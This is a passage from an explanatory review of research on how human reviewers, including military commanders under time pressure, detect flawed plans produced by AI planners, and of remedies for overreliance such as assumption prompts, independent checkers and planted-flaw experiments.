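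The option to have a plan rewritten showed the opposite pattern. Participants' trust rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and their accuracy was only 69 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants expected the planner to correct itself on a second try, and so checked the new plan less carefully. A commander who sends a plan back with a comment and receives a new version seconds later could easily make the same assumption.

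### Questions that make reviewers look again

Another way to help reviewers is to make them think before they can approve anything, using what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such functions on the plans that many language-model tools now show before they carry out a request.

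Their 214 participants, also from Prolific, each reviewed five plans for writing tasks, such as analyzing customers' comments on an app or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had written the plans and the resulting drafts in advance. Three plans contained a planted error (an unsuitable step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps), which carried through to the draft. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered a prompt or clicked "Proceed", then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers read the feedback to see whether it identified the error, or correctly found none.

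One prompt asked participants to pick a step of the plan and work out what the AI had assumed when choosing it. They could select an assumption from a short list or write their own. A "what if" prompt asked them to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants answered both prompts, and a control group answered neither.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, which they measure as the share of flawed outputs that participants accepted (one minus the catch rate). Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the "what if" prompt, a significant difference (p = 0.008), but neither prompt differed significantly from the "Proceed" button. The result therefore favors the assumptions prompt over the "what if" prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that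 either is better than no prompt. The test also seems to have treated 285 judgments by 95 people as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. False rejection rates did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so there is no sign that the prompts just made people more suspicious in general.

A further analysis in the paper contradicts the main result. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). They do not explain the reversal, but they may have mistakenly modeled the odds of inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. If so, the assumptions prompt roughly halved the odds of a wrong judgment. This error would also explain why tasks with planted errors look easier in the adjusted analysis,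 although participants did worse on them. Until someone repeats the analysis, it is safest to treat the benefit as unproven.

Participants' ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, though they found the assumptions prompt less demanding than the two prompts together. They rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, even though the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues write that people considered the "what if" prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the "what if" prompt.

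The interviews help explain how the assumptions prompt might work. Only four of the 12 participants began by reading the plan, and five went straight to the draft. The prompts led them back to steps they had skipped and to the source documents. One participant did not know where to begin checking until the prompt pointed to a particular step, and then noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that nobody had given it. A staff officer who asked about the assumptions behind the launcher strike could likewise realize that the drone's success probability assumes a clear sky.

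This design could leave some flaws in military plans unnoticed. GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions for each step, so the list left out any assumption the model did not generate. Each question was also attached to a step in the plan, so no question covered a missing step. Ghosh and colleagues included a plan with a missing step, but they did not design the study to compare kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the prompt helped there. If a plan omitted jamming before the fighter's approach, questions about the existing steps might never lead a reviewer to notice the omission.

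### Reviewing an agent's predictions

Researchers at Oregon State University worked on the same problem with AI agents that play strategy games. In an earlier study, Anderson and colleagues found that no single kind of explanation was clearly best. As Dodge, Anderson and colleagues recount in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), the group suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an agent that had no coherent picture of its own world, so they built an agent that plans ahead.

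The new agent plays a version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy troops and send them along two lanes toward the other side's bases. Before each purchase, it ranks the possible actions, predicts the situation after its own move and the enemy's, and estimates the chance of winning from there. It then chooses the action that does best against a strong reply. It learned to make these predictions and estimates through training, but it searches possible futures much as a conventional planner does. The explanation shows part of that search as a branching diagram.

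In a study of 22 students who had played such games, half saw the diagram and half saw only the agent's evaluation of its immediate choices. Students with the diagram made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. Nine of the 48 comments and four of the 20 pointed to flaws in the agent's reasoning. In their other early studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues observed that participants could use such diagrams to show that the agent's predictions were wrong. These studies were small and recorded what people said, but did not count the errors they missed.

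The researchers then noticed that participants had to work out how to use the diagram as well as understand it. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which a unit discusses what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. In their version, a facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective, and the reviewer then answers similar questions about each of the agent's decisions.

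The main test is in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022). Its 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. All of them watched the agent lose a game, predicted its next move at two points, and then searched the same diagram for problems. About half followed the review procedure, which required them to describe what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. This group also worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label each problem they found.

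The diagrams contained ten faults. The researchers found these in the agent's predictions and exaggerated some to give people a chance of noticing them. Five were impossible predictions about the next situation. For example, the agent expected two new units of a type when the only building that makes them can produce one per round. The other five were wrong estimates of the outcome. In one case, the agent gave itself a more than 99 percent chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1 percent chance if it bought two.

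| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were significant. Khanna and colleagues also write that reviewers who followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure compares odds. The share of faults found was about three times as high. People who followed the procedure found more real faults without a fall in the accuracy of their reports, which suggests better judgment and not just more suspicion. (Someone who reported the same fault twice lowered the share of reports that matched, so the 18 percent understates how often they were right.)

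Both groups had the same explanation, so the gain came from the procedure. People given only the explanation found 8 percent of the faults, even though they knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find its mistakes. Those who also followed the procedure still missed more than three quarters. Participants had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision, and those who followed the procedure took significantly longer but did not report a significantly higher workload.

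The most successful reviewers seem to have checked the diagram for inconsistencies. People whose labels for their findings mentioned counting, the rules of the game or the agent's predictions tended to find more faults (correlations of 0.45 to 0.54). One of them noticed that the figures for a situation added up to nine marines when only six appeared on the map. This kind of check works when a fault contradicts something else on the screen. It would not catch the drone's 0.9 under cloud, because nothing in the launcher plan contradicts that figure.

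People who know how the software works can find faults too. In a case study from *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), three of the software's developers and two of its designers examined similar diagrams of a game-playing agent's reasoning. They began with 13 games it had lost, because a loss suggested that it had reasoned badly somewhere. Among other faults, they found that it had not fully learned some key constraints of the game. They knew how each game had ended, which is a useful clue that a commander lacks before a strike.

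### The dispute over explanations and overreliance

Most research on overreliance concerns single decisions, such as one diagnosis or one exam question. There, researchers disagree about whether explanations help.

Skeptics think explanations mostly make people accept more of an AI's suggestions. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, they argue that people avoid effort where they can and take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that interfaces that forced people to think about an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective interfaces frustrating or complicated. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI teams by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone to support the view that explanations can fail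 to reduce overreliance and may even increase it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the machine against the benefit, and trust it when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. An explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough.

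A simple inequality shows where the two sides differ. A reviewer has a reason to check a plan if

p × q × L > k,

where p is the chance that the plan is flawed, as the reviewer sees it, q is the chance that a check would find the flaw, L is the loss from approving a flawed plan and k is the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasize that an explanation can lower k. The skeptics emphasize that it can lower p, because a plan that comes with reasons looks less likely to be wrong.

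An explanation can make a plan seem less likely to be flawed and also make it quicker to check, so its effect on checking depends on the size of each change. Suppose approving a flawed plan is as bad as losing 100 minutes of staff time, and a 10-minute check finds half of all flaws. A reviewer who thinks 30 percent of plans are flawed expects a check to save 15 minutes, which is more than it takes, and so checks. If a fluent explanation lowers that estimate to 10 percent, the expected saving falls to 5 minutes and the reviewer stops checking. But if the explanation also shortens the check to 2 minutes, checking is worthwhile again. Improvements in the planner also lower the reviewer's estimate, so people may check less just as the remaining flaws become harder to spot.

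The experiments on plans loosely fit the argument that explanations help when they make checking easier. Chen and colleagues' explanations reduced the check to a single step, and people became better at judging the plans. Khanna and colleagues' diagrams were laborious to search, and people without a procedure found almost nothing. However, none of these researchers varied only the effort of checking. They also didn't test the situation that most worries skeptics, a flawed plan justified by a fluent explanation. Chen and colleagues' explanations were always right, and participants in the Oregon State experiment knew in advance that the agent had made mistakes.

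Newer experiments suggest that the content and timing of an explanation matter more than whether there is one. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people solved 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI adviser. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

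Doctors took more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, when they trusted it more. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 percent if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise. In the table above, trust moved people between the persuaded and suspicious rows.

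Srinivasan and Thomason then chose explanations to counter each person's current level of trust. People with low trust saw reasons in favor of the AI's answer. People with high trust saw reasons why it might be wrong, called counter-explanations. This reduced the two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by up to 38 percent. Forced pauses reduced only the acceptance of wrong advice. The 38 percent is the best result across several settings, and the method relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behavior alone, but the estimates were not accurate enough.

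A planner with a written model could produce a counter-explanation without detecting any flaw in its plan. It could do this by stating when its choice would change, for example if the drone success probability fell below 0.7. The reader would then know when to reject the plan, whereas the usual comparison, 0.72 against 0.56, is a reason to accept it.

The comparisons that planning researchers favor may still have some advantage over other explanations. Ghosh and colleagues cite *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a 2025 paper by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, among several designs that reduced overreliance or helped people learn. Its explanations compare the recommended choice with the one a person would probably have made. But those studies involve choices between a few options. If a plan for ten launchers differs from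 its alternative in 40 places, the comparison may also take a lot of work to check.

Which side is right may also depend on the flaw. If the search missed a better plan, a good comparison makes checking for one almost effortless. If the model leaves out a factor, the same comparison makes the omission no easier to check for and makes the plan look better reasoned.

### What carries over to military plans

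The studies differ from a commander's review in how definitely a plan can be judged. Whether a step in a writing plan is unsuitable is partly a matter of taste, while anyone with a pencil can follow the balls from room to room and check whether a robot plan works. A strike plan combines definite facts, such as whether the fighter arrives in time, with probabilities that nobody can verify from the screen. Volunteers' results on robot plans are probably a fair guide to how people check timing and preconditions, but a poor guide to how they judge a probability like 0.9.

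Flaws were also much more common in these experiments than they may be in practice. Half of the language model's robot plans were wrong, as were three of the five writing plans, and the gamers knew that the agent would lose. People look for errors when they expect them. An officer who has approved 50 sound plans in a row has far less reason to look closely at the next one, so the catch rates in these studies are probably higher than they would be with a reliable planner. The volunteers also had more time than an officer would, but less to lose, because a mistake only cost them a bonus.

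Experience should help officers notice a factor missing from the model, such as cloud, that a volunteer from Prolific would probably overlook. A survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) offers a little support. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it found that people who were confident in their own abilities kept scrutinizing an AI's output, while people who were confident in the AI thought less critically. But the survey relied on self-reports, and the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, also professionals, accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses when they trusted the AI.

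*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a naval game in which participants play a commander with two AI advisers, one for defense and one for offense. Once a minute, they decide how many aircraft to send to each region. The game is closer to a commander's position than the writing tasks are, since it has conflicting advice, limited aircraft and time pressure. It still differs from reviewing a plan, because players make a series of small allocations and can correct a bad one a minute later.

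The review procedure may transfer best, since officers already know it from training. Its questions would have to come before the strike, when nobody can yet ask what happened. A commander could write down a preferred kill chain, and the main reason for it, before opening the planner's proposal. Someone who had written "radar aircraft, because of the cloud" would then have an alternative and a reason to compare with the planner's. Khanna and colleagues had both groups predict the agent's move in advance, so their results don't show how much this step contributes. Writing down a chain would also take time, and if a launcher will leave in 20 minutes, the planner's best chain has only four minutes to spare.

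## Do commanders catch flawed plans under time pressure, and how could that be tested?

The evidence closest to a commander's situation comes from airline pilots and cadets at the US Military Academy. In a flight-planning experiment, four of ten pilots chose a poor route after software suggested it. The cadets rarely followed wrong advice, but they were identifying aircraft, which is simpler than judging a plan. Neither group had a commander's staff, number of options or responsibility for a strike.

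### Pilots and a poor route

*Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots replanned flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 flight hours with airlines and 1,800 in military aircraft. Each was randomly assigned one of three versions of a planning program, all of which displayed current and forecast weather and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. In the sketching version, pilots had to draw each route themselves, point by point. The request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both features and suggested a route at the start of each case.

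On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program made a poor suggestion because it treated the weather forecast as certain. With its strictest limits, it recommended an eastern route between two severe storm cells. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the cells could have grown together across the route. Pilots who allowed light turbulence and rain got a more sensible western route.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
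|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With ten pilots per version, the difference between one and four could easily be chance (p = 0.30 by Fisher's exact test). The pilots' reasoning is more informative. Nine of the ten with the automatic version examined alternatives to its suggestion. Several produced the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes late in the flight, rejected the route for that reason alone and went back to the program's route. They showed no sign of considering whether the forecast around the eastern route might be wrong. One of them said afterward that he preferred the western route.

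An explanation that compares two plans may not be enough for commanders to catch a flawed recommendation. These pilots had the alternative on the screen and still chose badly, because they looked for faults in the alternative and not in the recommendation.

An earlier case suggests why drawing a route might help. Two of the ten pilots who sketched a route took the program's route around a storm, compared with nine of ten with each of the other two versions. Six of the sketchers chose a path farther from the storm. The differences between the versions were significant (p < 0.004). To draw the route, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where they could turn toward their destination, and there they saw how close the forecast storm was. Some wondered aloud what would happen if it moved. Most pilots with the other versions judged the finished route from a national map. All the routes were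 reasonable in this case, so the sketchers' extra caution did not make their choices more correct.

Planning by hand sometimes produced poor routes. In another case, four of the ten sketchers took a route that burned about 3 percent more fuel and lasted 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers in that case had not checked the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketcher went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. Another drew the poor eastern route without any prompting.

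Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. This gives less reason to expect experienced officers to notice what software omits, though the study was small and all 30 pilots were experienced. The pilots had about 90 minutes for four cases, far more time than a commander has when facing a mobile launcher. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground.

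### Agents that show more of their reasoning

The pilots' program gave no reasons for its routes, but Army-related research on unmanned vehicles has varied how much an agent reveals. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup for every mission, and each participant worked with three levels of information about the agent.

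A later paper, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), concluded from operators' own ratings that they can benefit from seeing more information without a higher workload. Trust did not rise further when the display also included the agent's uncertainty. That may be a good result, because commanders ought to trust a plan less when the planner reports doubt about it. Neither finding shows how often people catch flawed plans. Offering two plans is a limited safeguard, since both may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

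### Cadets and wrong advice

Psychologists also call overreliance automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the software's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the best informed.

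In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, and in some cases could see only part of it. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

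In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the young civilians did so 9.0 percent of the time. Both percentages are out of all those trials, including the ones where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

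The cadets were better at the task to begin with. In untimed practice they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but the study cannot establish that military training caused it. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

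Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This should not be read as a false rejection rate, because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 such trials, and the analysis includes 516. It apparently counts cadets who had already given the AI's recommended answer as having rejected the advice, though they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

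Cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human made no significant difference. A planner's test record might therefore be useful to a commander, if it covers conditions like those of the mission.

The cadets are future officers, but Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now". None of them received an explanation, and they could check each aircraft in seconds against a printed guide, whereas a commander has no such guide for a strike plan.

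### What is different for a commander

Commanders rarely see raw output. Park and colleagues write that a staff usually analyzes the mission, develops courses of action and tests them in wargames and simulations before anyone chooses one. They add that these steps may overlap when time is short, and that security restrictions still limit public evaluations of complete systems for this work.

A staff that filters plans first can help a great deal, but only if its mistakes differ from the commander's. Like the earlier reviewer, the staff might catch half the flawed plans and reject a tenth of the sound ones. Given 100 plans, 30 of them flawed, it would then pass on 78, including 15 flawed ones. A commander with the same rates and independent judgment would approve 7.5 flawed plans and 56.7 sound ones, so about 12 percent of the approved plans would be flawed. A commander who overlooked exactly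 what the staff overlooked would approve all 15 flawed plans but still reject a tenth of the remaining sound ones, raising the flawed share from 19 to 21 percent. A staff and a commander who read the same screen are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The time available varies widely. Planning a day's air missions has long taken 72 hours, according to CSET, which thinks software could shorten this. The launcher, by contrast, leaves within 20 minutes. Under cloud, the right chain uses the radar aircraft, the satellite and the missile battery, and takes 17 minutes. A commander who takes more than three minutes to notice the cloud loses that option, and the best remaining chain has a 0.24 probability of success.

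Responsibility also changes behavior, but the direction is hard to predict. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which could make a commander too ready to reject a strike. Pressure to act quickly has the opposite effect. Accidents have involved both too little and too much reliance on automation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting, by the paper's account, their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which automation failures in the Patriot missile system and an established practice of relying on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths.

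Commanders remain answerable even when the data is at fault. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British think tank RUSI, reports that a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. RUSI considers it almost certain that AI tools helped prepare the strike but attributes the error to people. It also says the extent of human oversight of such tools in the war is unclear, so we cannot tell from this case whether anyone had a realistic chance to catch the mistake.

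### Six thousand options in an hour

Two vendors in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. A person reviewing one vendor's solutions as fast as they appeared would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. Spending two minutes on each solution and its explanation would take one person more than 200 hours, or a cell of 20 people more than 10 hours if they did nothing else. Even with shorter explanations that took ten seconds per solution, one person would need about 17 hours.

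A person or a program therefore has to choose which options people see. Suppose the screen shows three for each of the 20 problems, which leaves one minute for each option. Showing the three with the highest scores can hide the alternative the commander needs. In the launcher example, the four highest-scoring chains all use the camera drone. A commander could read three accurate explanations, compare the three chains carefully and still have no option that works under cloud.

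Ranking plans by their estimated chance of success also tends to put overestimated plans at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has 300 options, that each would truly succeed with probability 0.60, and that the estimates contain random errors, typically about 0.05 in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 0.74. That option ranks first because its error happened to be the most favorable, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Plans with serious errors may therefore be more common at the top of the list than in the full set.

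Layton and colleagues suggested that software should offer the best solution of each kind, such as the best route north of a storm and the best one south of it. The launcher screen would then show the best chain that uses the drone and the best that uses the radar aircraft. This is better than showing the top three, but someone has to decide which differences matter, and Layton and colleagues warned that people may fixate on the options shown and miss a better one. Software could also prioritize options whose ranking would change if one assumption changed slightly, because human knowledge is most likely to affect the choice there.

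### Four remedies and their cost

Once a few options are on the screen, the staff can look for flaws in them in four ways. The table lists the flaws each method should expose, inferred from how it works, because no experiment covered here has compared all four.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Likely to miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive questions on demand | Incomplete search | Flaws that nobody asks about, factors missing from the model | Nearly 5 minutes per question in one study |
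| List of assumptions to confirm | Wrong data, changed facts | A wrong objective, factors missing from the model | Perhaps a minute, if staff can look up the facts |
| Independent checker or simulation | Errors in anything it represents better than the planner | Errors it shares with the planner | Under a second for a simple check, possibly minutes for a simulation |
| Human plan made first | Missing factors, wrong objective | Errors in data the person also trusts | Perhaps a minute for a sketch, about 19 minutes for a full plan |

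Questions on demand let commanders pursue their own doubts, and take time only when asked. The planner may answer in seconds, but the volunteers in Krarup and colleagues' test spent nearly five minutes on each question. At that speed, one question about the launcher would take more than the four minutes the commander has to spare. The pilots had similar "what if" tools, and several used them to produce the better route and then rejected it. This method is therefore better for a staff preparing tomorrow's missions than for a commander with minutes to decide.

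A list of assumptions directs attention to facts outside the plan. For the launcher, it would contain the thresholds already mentioned: 0.7 for the drone, 0.7 for the fighter and 16 minutes for the launcher's stay. Staff can divide up the list, with the weather officer considering the drone and an intelligence officer checking how long the launcher will stay. People may tick the boxes without checking, so a good list would ask for the latest observation and its time, which are harder to supply from habit than a "yes". It should also name major factors that the model leaves out, such as weather, which staff would have to add themselves. The evidence that assumption prompts improve judgment is still inconclusive.

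Of these remedies, only an independent checker is fast enough to examine all 6,000 options. Suppose that 30 percent of the options are flawed, and that the checker catches 70 percent of the flawed ones but also rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. It would pass 3,780 sound options and 540 flawed ones. People would still have less than a second for each, so they would also need a shortlist, but a much smaller share of the shortlist would be flawed.

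A checker adds most when its data differ from the planner's. For example, one with live weather data could flag every camera flight under cloud. Layton and colleagues proposed a similar alert for routes too close to a developing storm. But a checker could also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

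The pilot study provides some support for having people plan first. Pilots who drew their own routes thought more about whether the forecast was wrong, and only one chose the poor route. But they never saw a suggestion from the computer, so the study does not show whether they would have rejected one. The cadets answered before they saw any advice and seldom switched to a wrong answer, but that experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first. People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when the machine is right.

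Writing a complete plan usually takes too long, and in DASH-3 about half of the crews' plans did not work. A one-line note of the commander's preferred kill chain and the reason for it might keep much of the benefit of a complete plan, but it will not reveal an outdated missile count.

Commanders can also gain time by approving a plan in stages, because sending a sensor does not commit them to a strike. If the radar aircraft and the drone both leave immediately, the staff can examine the choice of weapon until the first confirmation arrives, and can still use the radar chain if there is cloud. This uses an extra aircraft, which may be needed elsewhere.

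### A test with planted flaws

An experiment could compare these remedies by giving staffs a mix of sound and flawed plans and recording which ones they reject. Each staff might consist of three officers and a commander, and would be randomly assigned to one of five groups. The control group would see each plan and its predicted results. The other four groups would each have the same screen plus a different remedy.

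Every staff would judge 20 plans in random order, with four minutes for each. Fifteen would be sound and five flawed, one for each kind of flaw:

- The data give the battery four missiles, but it has none.
- The planner sends a camera under cloud because its model has no weather.
- The objective rewards aircraft destroyed and leaves a damaged ship without an escort.
- The search gives the only jamming aircraft to the wrong strike.
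- The rules of engagement change after the planner has finished.

The briefing material has to contain clues to the flaw, or commanders could catch it only by luck. For example, the cloud might appear in a weather report among its 20 pages. The planner would have to write the explanations with its flaw left in place, because a writer who knew about the flaw would give it away.

Some of the sound plans should look wrong, such as one that uses a weaker weapon on one target to save a better weapon for another. Otherwise, a remedy that makes officers reject anything unusual would appear to work. A panel that knows the full scenario should decide in advance which plans are sound, rather than judging them by the simulated result of a single strike.

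The main measures are the catch rate, the false rejection rate and the time to a decision. The time to a decision should include time spent using the remedy, such as the time a staff takes to write its own plan. Officers should also give a reason for each rejection, which would separate those who noticed the cloud from those who rejected the flawed plan for the wrong reason. Recording the staff's verdict before the commander's could show whether the commander caught anything the staff had missed.

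Suppose that officers catch 50 percent of flawed plans without help and a remedy raises this to 70 percent. With the usual standards, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of judgments of flawed plans needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

This assumes that the judgments are independent, but five judgments by the same staff are not, because a careful staff will tend to do well on all of them. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flawed plans per staff and ρ measures how alike a staff's judgments are. With m = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Each group then needs 162 judgments, or 33 staffs, for a total of 165 staffs and 660 officers across the five groups. Comparing four remedies with the same control group creates four chances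 of a false success, and a standard correction would raise the number of staffs per group from 33 to about 47.

Few armed forces would release that many officers for an experiment. Testing one remedy against the control group would take 66 staffs, or 264 officers. The assumptions list is a sensible remedy to test first because it costs little and could work within four minutes. Researchers could rehearse the procedure with cadets, but Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers, other branches and noncommissioned officers, who may respond differently.

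With 33 staffs per group, the test would yield only 33 judgments of each kind of flaw, enough to detect a rise from 50 to about 81 percent but not to 70. The false rejection rate would also be uncertain. Fifteen sound plans per staff give 495 judgments, but with the same ρ these are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, enough to detect a rise from 10 to about 23 percent. Different staffs should see different versions of each flaw, so that the result does not depend on one particular storm or ship. The pilots' results differed from case to case, and Layton and colleagues had not predicted some effects of their own designs.

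The share of flawed plans is the hardest part of the design to make realistic. In this design, a quarter of the plans are flawed, and officers would soon learn to expect them. If only 3 in 100 were flawed, a staff judging 20 plans would see 0.6 flawed ones on average, and collecting 90 judgments of flawed plans would require 150 staffs per group, before any adjustment. It would be more practical to plant occasional flaws, over many months, in exercises that staffs already run, and remove each one before anyone acts on it. The officers would know that planted flaws were possible but not when to expect one. Results would come slowly, but they would show how well officers review plans after weeks in which nearly every plan was sound.
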